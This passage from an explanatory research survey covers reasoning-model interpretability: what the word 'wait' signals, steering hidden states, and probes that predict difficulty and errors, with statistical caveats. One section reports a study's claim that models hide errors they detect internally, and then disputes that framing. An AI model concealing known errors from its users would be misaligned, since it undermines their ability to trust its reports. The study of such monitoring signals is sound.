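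Repeated checks could still change the model's confidence without changing its answer. Hwang and colleagues measured this by stopping traces at many points and calculating the probability of the correct answer. In traces that ended correctly, this probability often jumped instead of rising steadily. They call a "wait" before the jump a "rethink" and one after it a "recall". A rethink often introduced another approach, while a recall typically came before a double-check. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes one trace with 17 uses of "wait" that followed this order. At the early ones, the model corrected its reading of the problem, but by the twelfth it had already derived and checked the answer, 49.

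A "rethink" does not necessarily cause the jump, since the label depends only on which came first. Hwang and colleagues compared two 32-billion-parameter models, one distilled from R1 with about 800,000 examples and the other, s1.1, trained on about 1,000. Before the jump, s1.1 wrote "wait" about 1.5 times as often as the other model, but each use was only about a quarter as likely to precede a large rise in the probability of the correct answer. This is apparently because s1.1 learned to write the word more thoroughly than it learned when to use it.

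The position of a backtrack can also help a reader tell useful revisions from fruitless ones. In *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026), the first backtrack on one set of competition problems typically came after about 2,000 words in correct traces and 3,000 in wrong ones. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that correct traces had fewer backtracks in every model and test, and that each backtrack was usually longer. A model that revises early and sticks with the new approach seems more likely to answer correctly than one that keeps starting again.

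Full changes of strategy are much rarer than the word "wait". In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) used GPT-4o to search for them in more than a million traces, mostly from small models, and found them in about 6%. Traces with a shift usually failed. On MATH-500, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was right in 14% of traces with a shift and 33% of those without. Harder problems explain part of this difference, but accuracy was still about 8 percentage points lower in traces with a shift when the researchers held the problem and sampling temperature fixed.

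The shifts did not consistently accompany uncertainty either. Higher next-token entropy roughly doubled the odds of a shift in crossword clues but nearly halved them in mathematics. This doesn't contradict the probe results, because average entropy over a trace is a crude measure of belief. It is still a reason not to read every change of strategy as a sign of doubt.

### Where "wait" comes from

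"Wait" could express a doubt, start new computation, follow a habit learned from training text, or do all three at once. DeepSeek's developers reported that words like "wait" became more frequent during reinforcement learning, and many people took this as a sign that the model was discovering how to reflect. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 cases in which developers applied reinforcement learning to a base model that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word remained almost absent in 17 of the cases. By contrast, 13 of 14 such base models adopted it after training on written reasoning traces.

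Reinforcement learning can also stop a model from writing "wait". Kou and colleagues trained a small model on 512 examples to begin sentences with "Wait", and it then used the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it never wrote the word in three million tokens, and its accuracy in mathematics had risen from 41% to 78%.

Even if a model inherited the habit of writing "wait", the word can still be informative. To test this, the researchers took a series of correct steps, made a copy with one arithmetic error, and had a model continue each version. In the final version of OLMo-3, trained by reinforcement learning, "wait" appeared within two sentences after 73.7% of the flawed passages and 25.4% of the correct ones. Before that training, the figures were 47.1% and 19.9%. The model's use of "wait" was therefore more than habit, because it depended strongly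 on whether the preceding work was correct.

How much a reader learns from "wait" depends on how common errors are. If one passage in ten contains an error, the final model's "wait" would follow a real error about 24% of the time, and the earlier model's about 21%. Training made the model catch many more errors but also raise more false alarms, so for a reader who sees only the word, "wait" became only slightly better evidence of an error. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the test shows that models react to visible mistakes. It is weaker evidence about whether "wait" reveals doubt when no mistake is visible.

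### Removing and inserting the word

If writing "wait" triggers useful computation, blocking the word should lower a model's accuracy. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) blocked words including "wait", "hmm", "but", "check" and "maybe". On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, QwQ-32B's traces became 31% shorter and its accuracy rose from 66.7% to 68.0%. Qwen3-32B's traces became 14% shorter and its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 64.4%. The test has only 30 problems, so these changes in accuracy are weak evidence that blocking the words helped or hurt.

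Smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned to reason by imitating a larger one, lost more than 12 percentage points on the same test, though they lost much less on easier problems. Imitation may have taught them to begin a check with a particular word, so that they seldom checked without it. The larger models could evidently check without the word. In one example, with the listed words blocked, Qwen3-32B still discarded a false solution and verified its result, but it skipped several repetitions of the same algebra.

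Hwang and colleagues also found a drop in accuracy, though a smaller one. When they suppressed the words most associated with errors, including "wait", the average accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 fell from 81.0% to 77.3%. This fits with imitation-trained models depending more on such words. QwQ-32B's accuracy also fell, from 74.7% to 70.1%, but this drop is hard to interpret because the words most associated with its errors included "the" and "in" but not "wait".

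Gains from adding "wait" are just as hard to attribute. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro gave models a second attempt at each problem with a cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. With the cue, 50,574 answers changed from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. On crossword clues, accuracy rose by only 0.45 points. These gains are measured against the first attempt, so any invitation to try again might have helped as much as "wait" did.

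A better control is to insert a neutral word at the same place. Kou and colleagues compared "Wait," with "Next," after correct steps. "Wait," led to a revision 15.8 percentage points more often according to one model acting as judge, but only 5.4 points more often according to another. An automatic check for changed values found no clear effect, but that check proved unreliable. It remains unsettled whether the word itself starts a revision or only accompanies one that was already likely.

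### Changing the state behind the word

The opposite experiment changes the hidden state and measures the effect on the next word. Cheng and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 9 after each proposed answer. They calculated a confidence direction from the hidden states that accompanied high and low ratings, using the same method that Ji and colleagues had used for expressed doubt. They then moved the hidden state along this direction at the last token of a proposed answer. Moving it towards low confidence raised the probability that the next word would be "wait" or a similar word by 0.36 to 0.42, depending on the model, while moving it towards high confidence lowered that probability by 0.22 to 0.34.

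Continuing the push towards higher confidence for the rest of the trace removed about four answer proposals and 1,300 tokens on average, with little loss of accuracy. Pushing towards lower confidence added nearly five proposals and 2,500 tokens. This is the strongest evidence that "wait" can depend on something like confidence. Even without intervention, models whose hidden states lay further towards high confidence were less likely to write a backtracking word next.

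Changing the visible wording affected the next word much less than changing the hidden state did. Replacing the proposed answer with a sentence that expressed confidence in it changed the chance of a backtracking word by between a 6% fall and a 1% rise, depending on the model, while changing the hidden state lowered it by 48% to 71%. Adding a confident sentence after the proposed answer made models finish sooner, but a neutral sentence that repeated the answer also did this to a lesser extent.

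Internal factors other than confidence can also lead a model to write "wait". Cheng and colleagues built a second direction from the difference between final proposals and those after which the model carried on. This direction changed the probability of backtracking about as much as the confidence direction did. But pushing a model from one end of the second direction to the other moved its confidence rating by only 0.6 to 1.2 points, compared with 4.3 to 6.1 for the confidence direction. A model could therefore become more likely to write "wait" with little change in its reported confidence.

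Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, found still more variety in the hidden states just before "wait". They decomposed the states of a small model distilled from R1 into 32,768 features and selected the 50 that most promoted the word and the 50 that most suppressed it. When they amplified the promoting features, many only produced strings such as "WaitWait", so these may affect little besides the word itself. Others changed the reasoning. In a problem about prime numbers, amplifying different features made the model return to its first approach, recall irrelevant facts, repeat that it did not know, or conclude. These results come from one problem, but they suggest that quite different states can lead to the same word.

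Experiments of this kind show what can produce "wait", which may differ from what usually produces it. Cheng and colleagues note that models may not use the confidence direction to the same extent on their own. The effect of an intervention may also depend on its timing. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Bigelow and colleagues found that changing hidden states had the most influence while a model was still uncertain between several answers.

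### Changes of belief without "wait"

A belief can also change without leaving a trace in the text. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a model that reasons through successive hidden states and writes nothing until it answers. In 32% of cases, the model favoured one option for at least three steps and then settled on another. It was more accurate in those cases, and in 72% of them the option it abandoned was the wrong one worded most like the question. Models that write out their reasoning may behave differently.

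A model may also stop writing "wait" without having become confident. Cheng and colleagues noticed that some traces end with a remark such as "Given how much time I have spent, I think I will go with X." The model commits to an answer, but its wording expresses no more confidence than before.

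## What do probes detect that the text does not show?

Probes on hidden states have often predicted a model's final answer or next backtrack before it appeared in the text. Researchers have also trained probes to estimate how hard a problem is and whether the model will get it wrong. The value of such a probe depends on how much it adds to what an observer could learn without it.

Observers can have three levels of access to a model. An ordinary user sees only the text. Some services also return token probabilities, which show whether the model gave "Danube" a probability of 0.6 or 0.99. Hidden states are available only to people who run the model themselves, which means its developer or, if the weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware. Two answers with the same token probabilities can still come from different hidden states, for instance if only one of the questions was on an unfamiliar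 subject.

### Reading difficulty from the question

Some probes use the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained such probes on 60 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on four fifths of a set of 500 questions with known difficulty scores and tested it on the rest.

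The best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the difficulty of problems from the AMC, a school mathematics competition, measured by students' results. Even a probe on a model with half a billion parameters reached 0.82. The best result was 0.81 for programming problems that people had attempted, but only 0.58 for GSM8K, a set of simple word problems whose difficulty was measured by language models' success rates.

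Lugoloobi and Russell concluded that models encode human difficulty better than difficulty for language models. But the problems differed as well as the source of the scores, and GSM8K problems are all fairly easy, so there is less variation to detect. In their later study, Lugoloobi and colleagues used the same AMC problems for both kinds of difficulty, with five combinations of model and effort setting. The table gives rank correlations:

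| Predictor | Human difficulty | Model's own success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.83–0.87 | 0.40–0.64 |
| Word frequencies in the question | 0.72–0.74 | 0.25–0.47 |
| Length of the question | 0.15 | 0.19–0.30 |

The probe again predicted human difficulty better than the model's own success rate, but the words of the question were enough for most of that performance. The probe outperformed word frequencies by 0.09 to 0.15 on human difficulty and by 0.15 to 0.19 on the model's success rate, so the hidden states added slightly more information about the model's success.

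Probe predictions from the question became less accurate when the model reasoned for longer. For GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics problems, the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort, while the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. A non-linear probe still reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information was present in a form the linear probe could not use.

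Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Already Knows*, used probes on a model's hidden states to predict whether it would answer a question correctly in all of three attempts. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the AUROC was 0.94 on a set of questions about images but only 0.67 on GSM8K. When they asked the model to judge the difficulty, the AUROC was about 0.5 on both sets. This shows that a model's hidden states can predict its failures even when its own assessment can't. However, they did not compare the probes with a simple classifier trained on the words of the questions, which had accounted for much of the signal in the AMC study. The probes also had to be trained separately for each model, since one trained on Qwen2.5-7B did no better than guessing on Llama-3.1-8B.

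A difficulty probe might only be detecting that the model is unsure how to begin its answer. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* tests this by comparing a probe with the entropy of the first token. The last two columns show how much of each predictor's correlation with human-rated difficulty remained after adjustment. The probe's correlation was adjusted for entropy, prompt length and topic, while entropy's was adjusted only for the probe's reading.

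| Model | Probe | Entropy | Probe, adjusted | Entropy, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| R1-distilled Qwen-7B | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.29 | −0.08 |

In the distilled model and Llama, the probe picked up information about difficulty that entropy did not provide. In Qwen2.5-7B, the simpler factors explained nearly all of the probe's success. The probe's estimate for Qwen2.5-7B also stayed almost constant while the model worked through a problem and fell only at the end, so it seems to reflect the problem more than the model's progress on it.

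### How to train an error probe

An error probe estimates whether a model's attempt at a question is wrong, based on both the question and the attempt. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained one for each of nine models, most of them ordinary chat models from the Qwen2.5 family.

They had each model solve 100 problems from MATH-500 in numbered steps, and labelled each solution 1 if its final answer was wrong and 0 if it was right. They then ran the problem and the finished solution through the model and stored the hidden state at the last token for several layers. After rescaling each number in these states to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, they looked for the weights w and constant b that minimized

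loss = −(1/N) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + ‖w‖² / 2C

where p = σ(w · h + b) is the estimated probability of an error, y is the label and N is the number of solutions. The first part penalizes confident mistakes. If the probe gives a solution a 0.73 probability of being wrong, the penalty is 0.31 if it is wrong and 1.31 if it is right. The second part penalizes large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights could otherwise fit 100 labels perfectly without learning anything general. The constant C, here 0.1, sets the balance between the two.

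To choose a layer, they trained the probe on 80 of the 100 solutions and tested it on the other 20, repeated this five times with different groups, and kept the layer with the highest average AUROC. They then retrained the probe on all 100 solutions, and for five of the models they also tested it on 200 new problems.

The probe for Qwen2.5-3B had an AUROC of 0.96 on the new problems, compared with 0.67 for a confidence rating from the model and 0.82 for sampling consistency. Probes for other models did less well. The one for Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 0.92 on the training problems to 0.72 on the new ones, and the one for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.74. The highest figure, 0.98 for Qwen2.5-72B, comes only from repeated splits of the 100 training problems.

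The highest scores may partly reflect whether solutions were cut off before they finished. Qwen2.5-72B solved only 33% of the problems while the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B solved 53%, which suggests that many of the larger model's failures had a cause other than poor mathematics. One possible cause is the limit on solution length, which was 512 tokens in some experiments and 1,024 in others. A solution cut off before its answer would count as wrong, and a probe on the last token could identify it just by detecting an unfinished sentence. With Qwen2.5-3B, ten training problems were enough for an AUROC of 0.92, which is consistent with the probe relying on such a simple cue.

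### Does the model conceal its errors?

For Qwen2.5-3B, a probe that read only the first step of a solution, and so couldn't depend on how the solution ended, had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier trained on word frequencies in the same first steps. Hedges appeared in none of the right solutions and 1% of the wrong ones. When asked afterwards to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, the model gave an average of 4.87 for right solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their errors internally and conceal them in their text.

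The gap of 0.20 between the probe and the classifier is uncertain because the first-step result comes from only 89 solutions. The probe's 95% interval runs from 0.63 to 0.84. If the classifier was also tested on 89 solutions, a standard approximation gives it an interval of about 0.47 to 0.71. These intervals overlap, so the true gap could be much smaller.

Word frequencies are also a poor way to look for mistakes in mathematics. In the study's example of a hidden error, the model had to work out how much milk a farmer collects in a week from 52 cows that each give 5 litres a day. It correctly calculated 260 litres a day, then multiplied by 30 instead of 7. The probe gave this solution a 0.93 probability of being wrong, while the model rated its confidence 5 out of 5. The researchers say no surface cue distinguishes the solution from a correct one, but anyone who reads it can see the mistake.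 A word-frequency classifier can't detect it because it doesn't check whether 30 is the right number of days.

The small difference in stated confidence, 4.55 versus 4.87, did carry some information about errors, since its AUROC of 0.67 is well above chance. The near absence of hedges is not very surprising, because these were mostly chat models writing numbered steps, and such models rarely hedge unless prompted to.

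"Conceal" is misleading for the more basic reason that anyone with the text and the model's weights could calculate the same hidden states, since the researchers obtained them by running the written solution through the model. The extra information comes from the weights. For example, the words "Who directed *Two of Us*?" don't show whether a particular model has learned the answer, but its hidden state after it processes them might. A gap between a probe and a text baseline therefore means that the model's processing of the text predicts errors better than the chosen baseline does, not that the model is withholding a warning.

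A high probe reading after the first step also does not mean that the model has detected an error, since it may not have made one yet. The problem might be of a kind that the model usually gets wrong, and only comparing attempts at the same problem can rule that out.

### Attempts to correct the errors

If a model's hidden states contain information about its errors, that information might help to correct them. Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using this information to correct errors in Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B.

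The first was to change the hidden state while the model was writing:

h(new) = h − α (h · ŵ) ŵ

Here ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. Setting α to 1 removes the part of the hidden state along the error direction, and larger values reverse it. For the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 53% to 55% or 56% at moderate settings and fell to 47% at the strongest. For the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 60% to 64% at best.

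The second was to generate 12 solutions to each problem and keep the one with the lowest error reading. Accuracy was 62% for the smaller model and 70% for the larger one, compared with 75% for both using a majority vote. At least one of the 12 solutions was right for about nine problems in ten, so better choices were available.

The third was to ask the models to revise their solutions. Revising every solution lowered accuracy by three percentage points, while revising only the wrong ones raised it by one. Even a perfect error detector would hardly have helped, because the models were bad at correcting their mistakes.

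In the last experiment, the researchers blended hidden states from a correct solution into a new attempt at the same problem. An equal blend reduced accuracy from 65% to 0% in the smaller model and from 33% to 7% in the larger one. Subtracting the error direction in this test raised the larger model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, but the published percentages are consistent with a sample of only 15 problems, so the gain would be two more right answers.

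Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". Their experiments show that the signal didn't help these methods correct errors, but they don't establish whether the model uses it. Choosing between solutions and requesting revisions don't test this. Blending is a poor test because a hidden state from another solution also brings in that solution's numbers and its place in the argument, which could disrupt the text whether or not the model uses the error signal. The first experiment comes closest to testing it, but the direction that best separates right from wrong in 100 solutions may not be one that later layers respond to.

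Other experiments have changed a model's behaviour by moving its hidden states along a probe's direction. Lugoloobi and Russell pushed Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B towards "easy" on their difficulty scale, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose at every level of predicted difficulty. In one example, the unmodified model repeated a single word until it reached the length limit, while the modified one wrote code and found the right answer. The direction affects what this model writes, but accuracy may have improved because the change prevented such loops rather than because it lowered the model's estimate of difficulty.

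*Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* describes a similar experiment on attention heads, the components that bring information from other positions into a hidden state. The researchers strengthened and weakened the heads most associated with difficulty, then measured the effect with a separately trained probe. In two models, adjusting these heads to make problems register as easier lowered the probe's difficulty reading more than adjusting randomly chosen heads did, but in Qwen2.5-7B the random heads had the larger effect. Whether the models' answers became longer or shorter also varied by model. There is some evidence, then, that models use information about difficulty, but no consistent account of how they use it.

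### Comparisons with better readers of text

Because a probe's advantage depends on the baseline, the most informative studies use a stronger reader than word counts. Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, used BERT, a small language model that they trained to classify text. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B solve three sets of mathematics problems, and trained both BERT and a small neural-network probe on 10,000 solutions for each model and set. Half of the solutions were right, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%:

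| Model and problems | BERT, question only | Probe, question only | BERT, full solution | Probe, full solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, algebra | 53.5% | 60.0% | 50.6% | 69.4% |
| Llama, olympiad | 69.1% | 76.4% | 66.9% | 75.9% |
| Llama, school exams | 66.2% | 69.1% | 62.4% | 70.9% |
| Mistral, algebra | 60.1% | 64.7% | 71.8% | 80.2% |
| Mistral, olympiad | 68.8% | 71.8% | 69.6% | 75.9% |
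| Mistral, school exams | 65.5% | 67.1% | 68.5% | 71.4% |

The probe did better in every comparison, by an average of about 4 percentage points before the model began its solution and 9 points after it finished. But on Llama's solutions, BERT did worse with the full text than with the question alone, although the extra text can only have added information. Part of the 9-point gap therefore comes from BERT's difficulty following mathematics.

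BERT improved most on Mistral's algebra solutions. The questions were multiple-choice, and when Mistral's result matched none of the options, it often wrote that the question or the options must contain a mistake. This may explain the improvement, because a classifier trained on full solutions can learn that such remarks often accompany wrong answers, while a count of hedges could easily miss them.

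A newer paper, *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026), found a much smaller gap between probes and a text baseline designed for reasoning traces. It tested Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. The baseline used only 11 surface features, including how often the trace checked its work or backtracked, where the final answer appeared, and the number and length of sentences. It predicted errors with AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.77, compared with 0.81 for the probe in both models.

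The researchers had decided beforehand that a probe would have to beat the baseline by 0.05 to count as using information in the hidden states. The probe's lead was smaller than that, but it was statistically significant, and adding the probe's output to the text features improved the predictions. A linear classifier did worse than the baseline with the same 11 text features, so using it as the only baseline would have made the hidden states seem to add more than they did.

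Subhnil and colleagues also examined which kinds of failure the probe could detect. They restarted the model from many points in each wrong trace to see whether it could still reach the right answer. In some traces it could recover from every point tested, while in others a single step made success very unlikely. In the larger model, the probe rated 47% of the recoverable traces as more likely right than wrong, compared with 81% of the traces ruined by a single step, so it was worst at detecting the ruined ones. A second probe, trained differently on the same hidden states, ranked the two kinds in the opposite order, so a probe's reading depends on its training as well as on the model. No single probe was better at finding the step that ruined a trace than a rule that picked a late step based on the trace's length.

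Hidden states can add even less on factual questions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares a probe with a baseline that includes the question's category, which largely determines how often the models are right. The probe predicted correct answers with accuracy 2.4 percentage points higher than the baseline's across all questions and 2.5 points lower on questions about obscure subjects. Both differences are within the variation between test runs. The paper's explanation is that the model determines whether it refuses a question, so its hidden states must contain that decision, but whether an answer is correct also depends on facts about the world that the model may not represent.

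Probes have a clearer advantage when researchers choose examples with misleading wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tests whether hidden states show what capability a request calls for. On 220 requests worded to suggest the wrong capability, probes on Llama-3.1-8B were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for three text baselines, including one that used sentence meanings as well as individual words. Capability is a different property from error, but researchers could test error probes the same way, using easy problems that look hard and hard problems that look easy.

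Another approach is to remove a known surface feature from the hidden states before training the probe. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) does this for prompt length by predicting each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state from the length and subtracting the prediction. This removes the linear effect of length, but topic and vocabulary could still influence the probe.

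### What token probabilities reveal

Token probabilities are easier to obtain than hidden states, and they can predict errors fairly well without any information about the words. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) treated uncertainty as a curve over the course of a trace. They summarized each curve with five numbers: its averages over the first quarter, the middle half and the last quarter, its overall slope, and how closely it followed a straight line.

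They did this for five models with up to 8 billion parameters, using three measures of uncertainty. The first two were next-token entropy and p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the token the model wrote. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.05 when p is 0.95. The third measure requires the model's weights, so someone who has only the probabilities cannot compute the full profile.

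On GSM8K, the full profile predicted errors with AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.81, and the entropy of the trace alone gave 0.68 to 0.79. Uncertainty was generally higher in wrong traces and fell less as they went on. The method was less reliable on a set of small logic puzzles, where entropy scored 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.53 to 0.66 for the other four models.

For one model, the first 300 tokens were enough for an AUROC of 0.80 on GSM8K. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that a system could use this to abandon a bad attempt early. But GSM8K problems are short, and a model without a long reasoning trace may often finish its solution within 300 tokens.

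Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, used only the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each position. Their confidence measure is

c = −(1/20) Σ log P(j)

The measure is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the logarithms of the other 19 tokens' probabilities are then large and negative. A small neural network trained on these values from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, with no access to the question or the text, could distinguish right traces from wrong ones on new questions. The values near the end of a trace were the most informative, perhaps partly because a model that has reached an answer tends to restate it in predictable words. Braun and colleagues' counting experiment showed that predictable text can change such measures even when the answer stays the same.

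Estimates of how much hidden states add to token probabilities vary widely. The gain was small in the reasoning models that Braun and colleagues tested. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a larger gain in a looped model, from 0.53 with token probabilities to 0.68 with hidden states, although the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.05 to 0.26. In that model, the hidden states still did not beat every reader of the visible text in comparisons across different questions.

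## Do these signals track the attempt or only the question?

Someone who knows that a model usually fails olympiad geometry can predict many of its errors without reading its solutions. A hedge count, a trace length or a probe can predict errors in the same way. If hard problems lead to more hedges, longer traces and distinctive hidden states, each of these signals will predict errors across a mixed set of problems, even if it doesn't differ between right and wrong attempts at any one problem. Difficulty, meaning the model's failure rate on a problem, is then a confounder because it affects both the signal and the outcome. A within-problem test removes this confounder by comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem.

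### How a score can reach 0.90 without reading the attempt

A pooled AUROC compares every wrong answer in a data set with every right one, whichever problems they belong to. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits it into two parts:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-problem AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-problem AUROC

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers are to the same problem.

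Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give an example with two questions and ten attempts at each. The model gets the easy question right nine times and the hard one right once. A score gives 1 to every answer to the easy question and 0 to every answer to the hard one, where a higher score means an answer is more likely to be right. The ten right and ten wrong answers make 100 pairs:

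| Right answer to | Wrong answer to | Pairs | Credit per pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | Hard question | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| Easy question | Easy question | 9 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Hard question | Hard question | 9 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Hard question | Easy question | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.90, even though the score doesn't distinguish between two attempts at the same question. In the formula, λ is 0.18, the within-problem AUROC is 0.5, and the between-problem AUROC is 81/82, or about 0.99.

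A better score might also rank every right attempt above every wrong attempt at the same question. The 18 same-question pairs would then count for 18 points instead of 9, but the pooled AUROC would rise only to 0.99. With more questions, λ (the share of same-question pairs) shrinks, and the gain almost disappears. When Zhou and colleagues tested five models on three sets of questions, about 99% of the pairs combined answers to different questions. Going from chance to perfect ranking within questions would have added only about 0.005 to the pooled AUROC. Many probe studies record just one attempt per problem, which makes λ zero, so even a high pooled AUROC in these studies can't show that a probe detects how an attempt is going.

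Good calibration doesn't show that a signal tracks the attempt either. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% on hard ones, and that states exactly those confidences. It is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every answer to the same question the same confidence. The paper's results from nine models were similar. The best-calibrated of four confidence measures was a rating of 0 or 1 that the model gave its own answer. This measure was the worst at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers to the same question, with a score of 52%. The probability that the model assigned to "1" when asked for that rating did best, at 62%.

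A signal can fail a within-problem test and still reveal uncertainty. Semantic entropy has one value per question, so all ten attempts get the same score and the within-problem AUROC is exactly 0.5. If a model's hedges followed semantic entropy perfectly, they would show which questions the model was uncertain about, but they wouldn't help anyone choose among its answers to the same question.

### Bulut's tests

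Bulut first measured how well a problem's difficulty alone predicts errors, using 192,315 solutions that DeepSeek-R1 had written for 91,573 mathematics problems. Bulut scored each solution by the share of other solutions to the same problem that were correct. For 92% of the problems there was only one other solution, so the score depended only on whether that one was correct. The score used neither the solution's text nor the problem's, yet its AUROC was 0.873. The same method reached 0.917 on graduate-level science questions answered by Llama-3.3-70B. According to Bulut, published AUROCs for probes on hidden states range from 0.79 to 0.95.

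The score did this well even though it ranks attempts at the same problem backwards. If one of two solutions is right, the right one scores 0, because the other is wrong, and the wrong one scores 1. All of its success therefore came from comparing attempts at different problems. A monitor couldn't use such a score, because it requires marked answers to the same problem. This result shows that difficulty could account for a probe's AUROC of 0.87, but it doesn't establish that difficulty is the actual cause.

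To test this, Bulut reconstructed a probe that Joey David published in 2025, which predicted success from the first few tokens of a reasoning trace. The data came from a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 256 attempts at each of 128 problems. After four tokens, the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to the 0.84 that David had reported. Within the 22 problems that had a good mix of right and wrong attempts, its AUROC was 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527), which is indistinguishable from guessing. The same was true at nine later points, up to token 512.

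The pooled AUROC also fell, to 0.586 by token 16 and about 0.55 from token 32 onward. If the probe had been tracking the attempt, it should have improved as the model wrote more. Bulut's explanation is that the hidden states of the first few tokens still reflect the prompt, and that this effect fades as the model writes.

Bulut preregistered the third test, fixing the method and the standard for success before seeing the results. Two small models, Gemma 4 E4B and Ministral 3 3B, attempted 89 mathematics problems. A baseline predicted success from the problem's rated difficulty, its topic, simple counts from its text and which model was answering. Bulut then added 15 measurements from the first 512 tokens, including next-token entropy and how much the hidden state changed from one token to the next. On the test problems, the AUROC rose from 0.828 to 0.853. The 95% interval for the gain ran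 from −0.054 to 0.167, so the test detected no improvement. But it used only 33 attempts, and the interval includes gains large enough to matter.

The 22-problem result is stronger evidence because its interval is much narrower. But a probe trained on mixed problems might learn difficulty and miss a weaker signal about the attempt. Bulut checked for this afterwards by subtracting each problem's average hidden state before training. The within-problem AUROC was still 0.490 at token 4, but reached 0.556 at token 32 and stayed slightly above 0.5 after that. When Bulut trained a separate probe for each problem, three of the 22 had a strong signal from the start, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92. In two of these, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered with hardly any reasoning. The three problems accounted for only 84 of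 the 2,178 failures.

Both tests of early signals used small models and looked only at the beginnings of mathematics traces. Bulut also got the hidden states for the reconstruction by running the stored text through a compressed copy of the model, which may have lost some information. Larger models or later points in a trace could give different results.

There may also be little to detect early in a trace. In another part of the study, Bulut cut traces short and had the models continue from the same point several times. At 148 of these points, one to three of the first four continuations succeeded. After eight continuations, 55 of the 148 points had three to five successes. If a model succeeds about half the time from the same partial trace, nothing in that trace can show which continuation will be right.

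### Signals that change with the attempt

Later hidden states contain more information about the attempt. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters made 32 attempts at each question. The researchers first trained ordinary probes on hidden states from about 15% of the way through each attempt. Averaged over the models, the probes' AUROC fell from 0.68 across questions to 0.55 among attempts at the same question on GSM8K, from 0.66 to 0.51 on MATH-500, and from 0.72 to 0.52 on a set of logic puzzles.

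They then trained probes on pairs of attempts at the same question, one right (h⁺) and one wrong (h⁻), by minimizing

loss = −Σ log σ( s(h⁺) − s(h⁻) )

plus a penalty on large weights. Here s is the probe's score. Anything that adds the same amount to the score of every attempt at a question cancels in the subtraction, so the probe gains nothing by recognizing hard questions. Near the end of the reasoning, these probes had within-problem AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.94.

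Part of that improvement comes from probing the model's state later, when the text may already make the answer clear. An ordinary probe on the state just before the answer scored between 0.48 and 0.92 within problems, and in one case it beat the new method. But for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, it scored 0.48 and the new method scored 0.91, so the training method can matter a lot.

He and colleagues could also use the new directions to change what a model wrote. When they pushed Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states towards "right" as it worked, its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 79.3% to 84.6%. The percentages are consistent with a test of 150 problems, which would mean eight more right answers. Most of the gain came from pushing at the start, where the probes were worst at telling attempts apart. Even a small change at that point can affect the rest of the solution.

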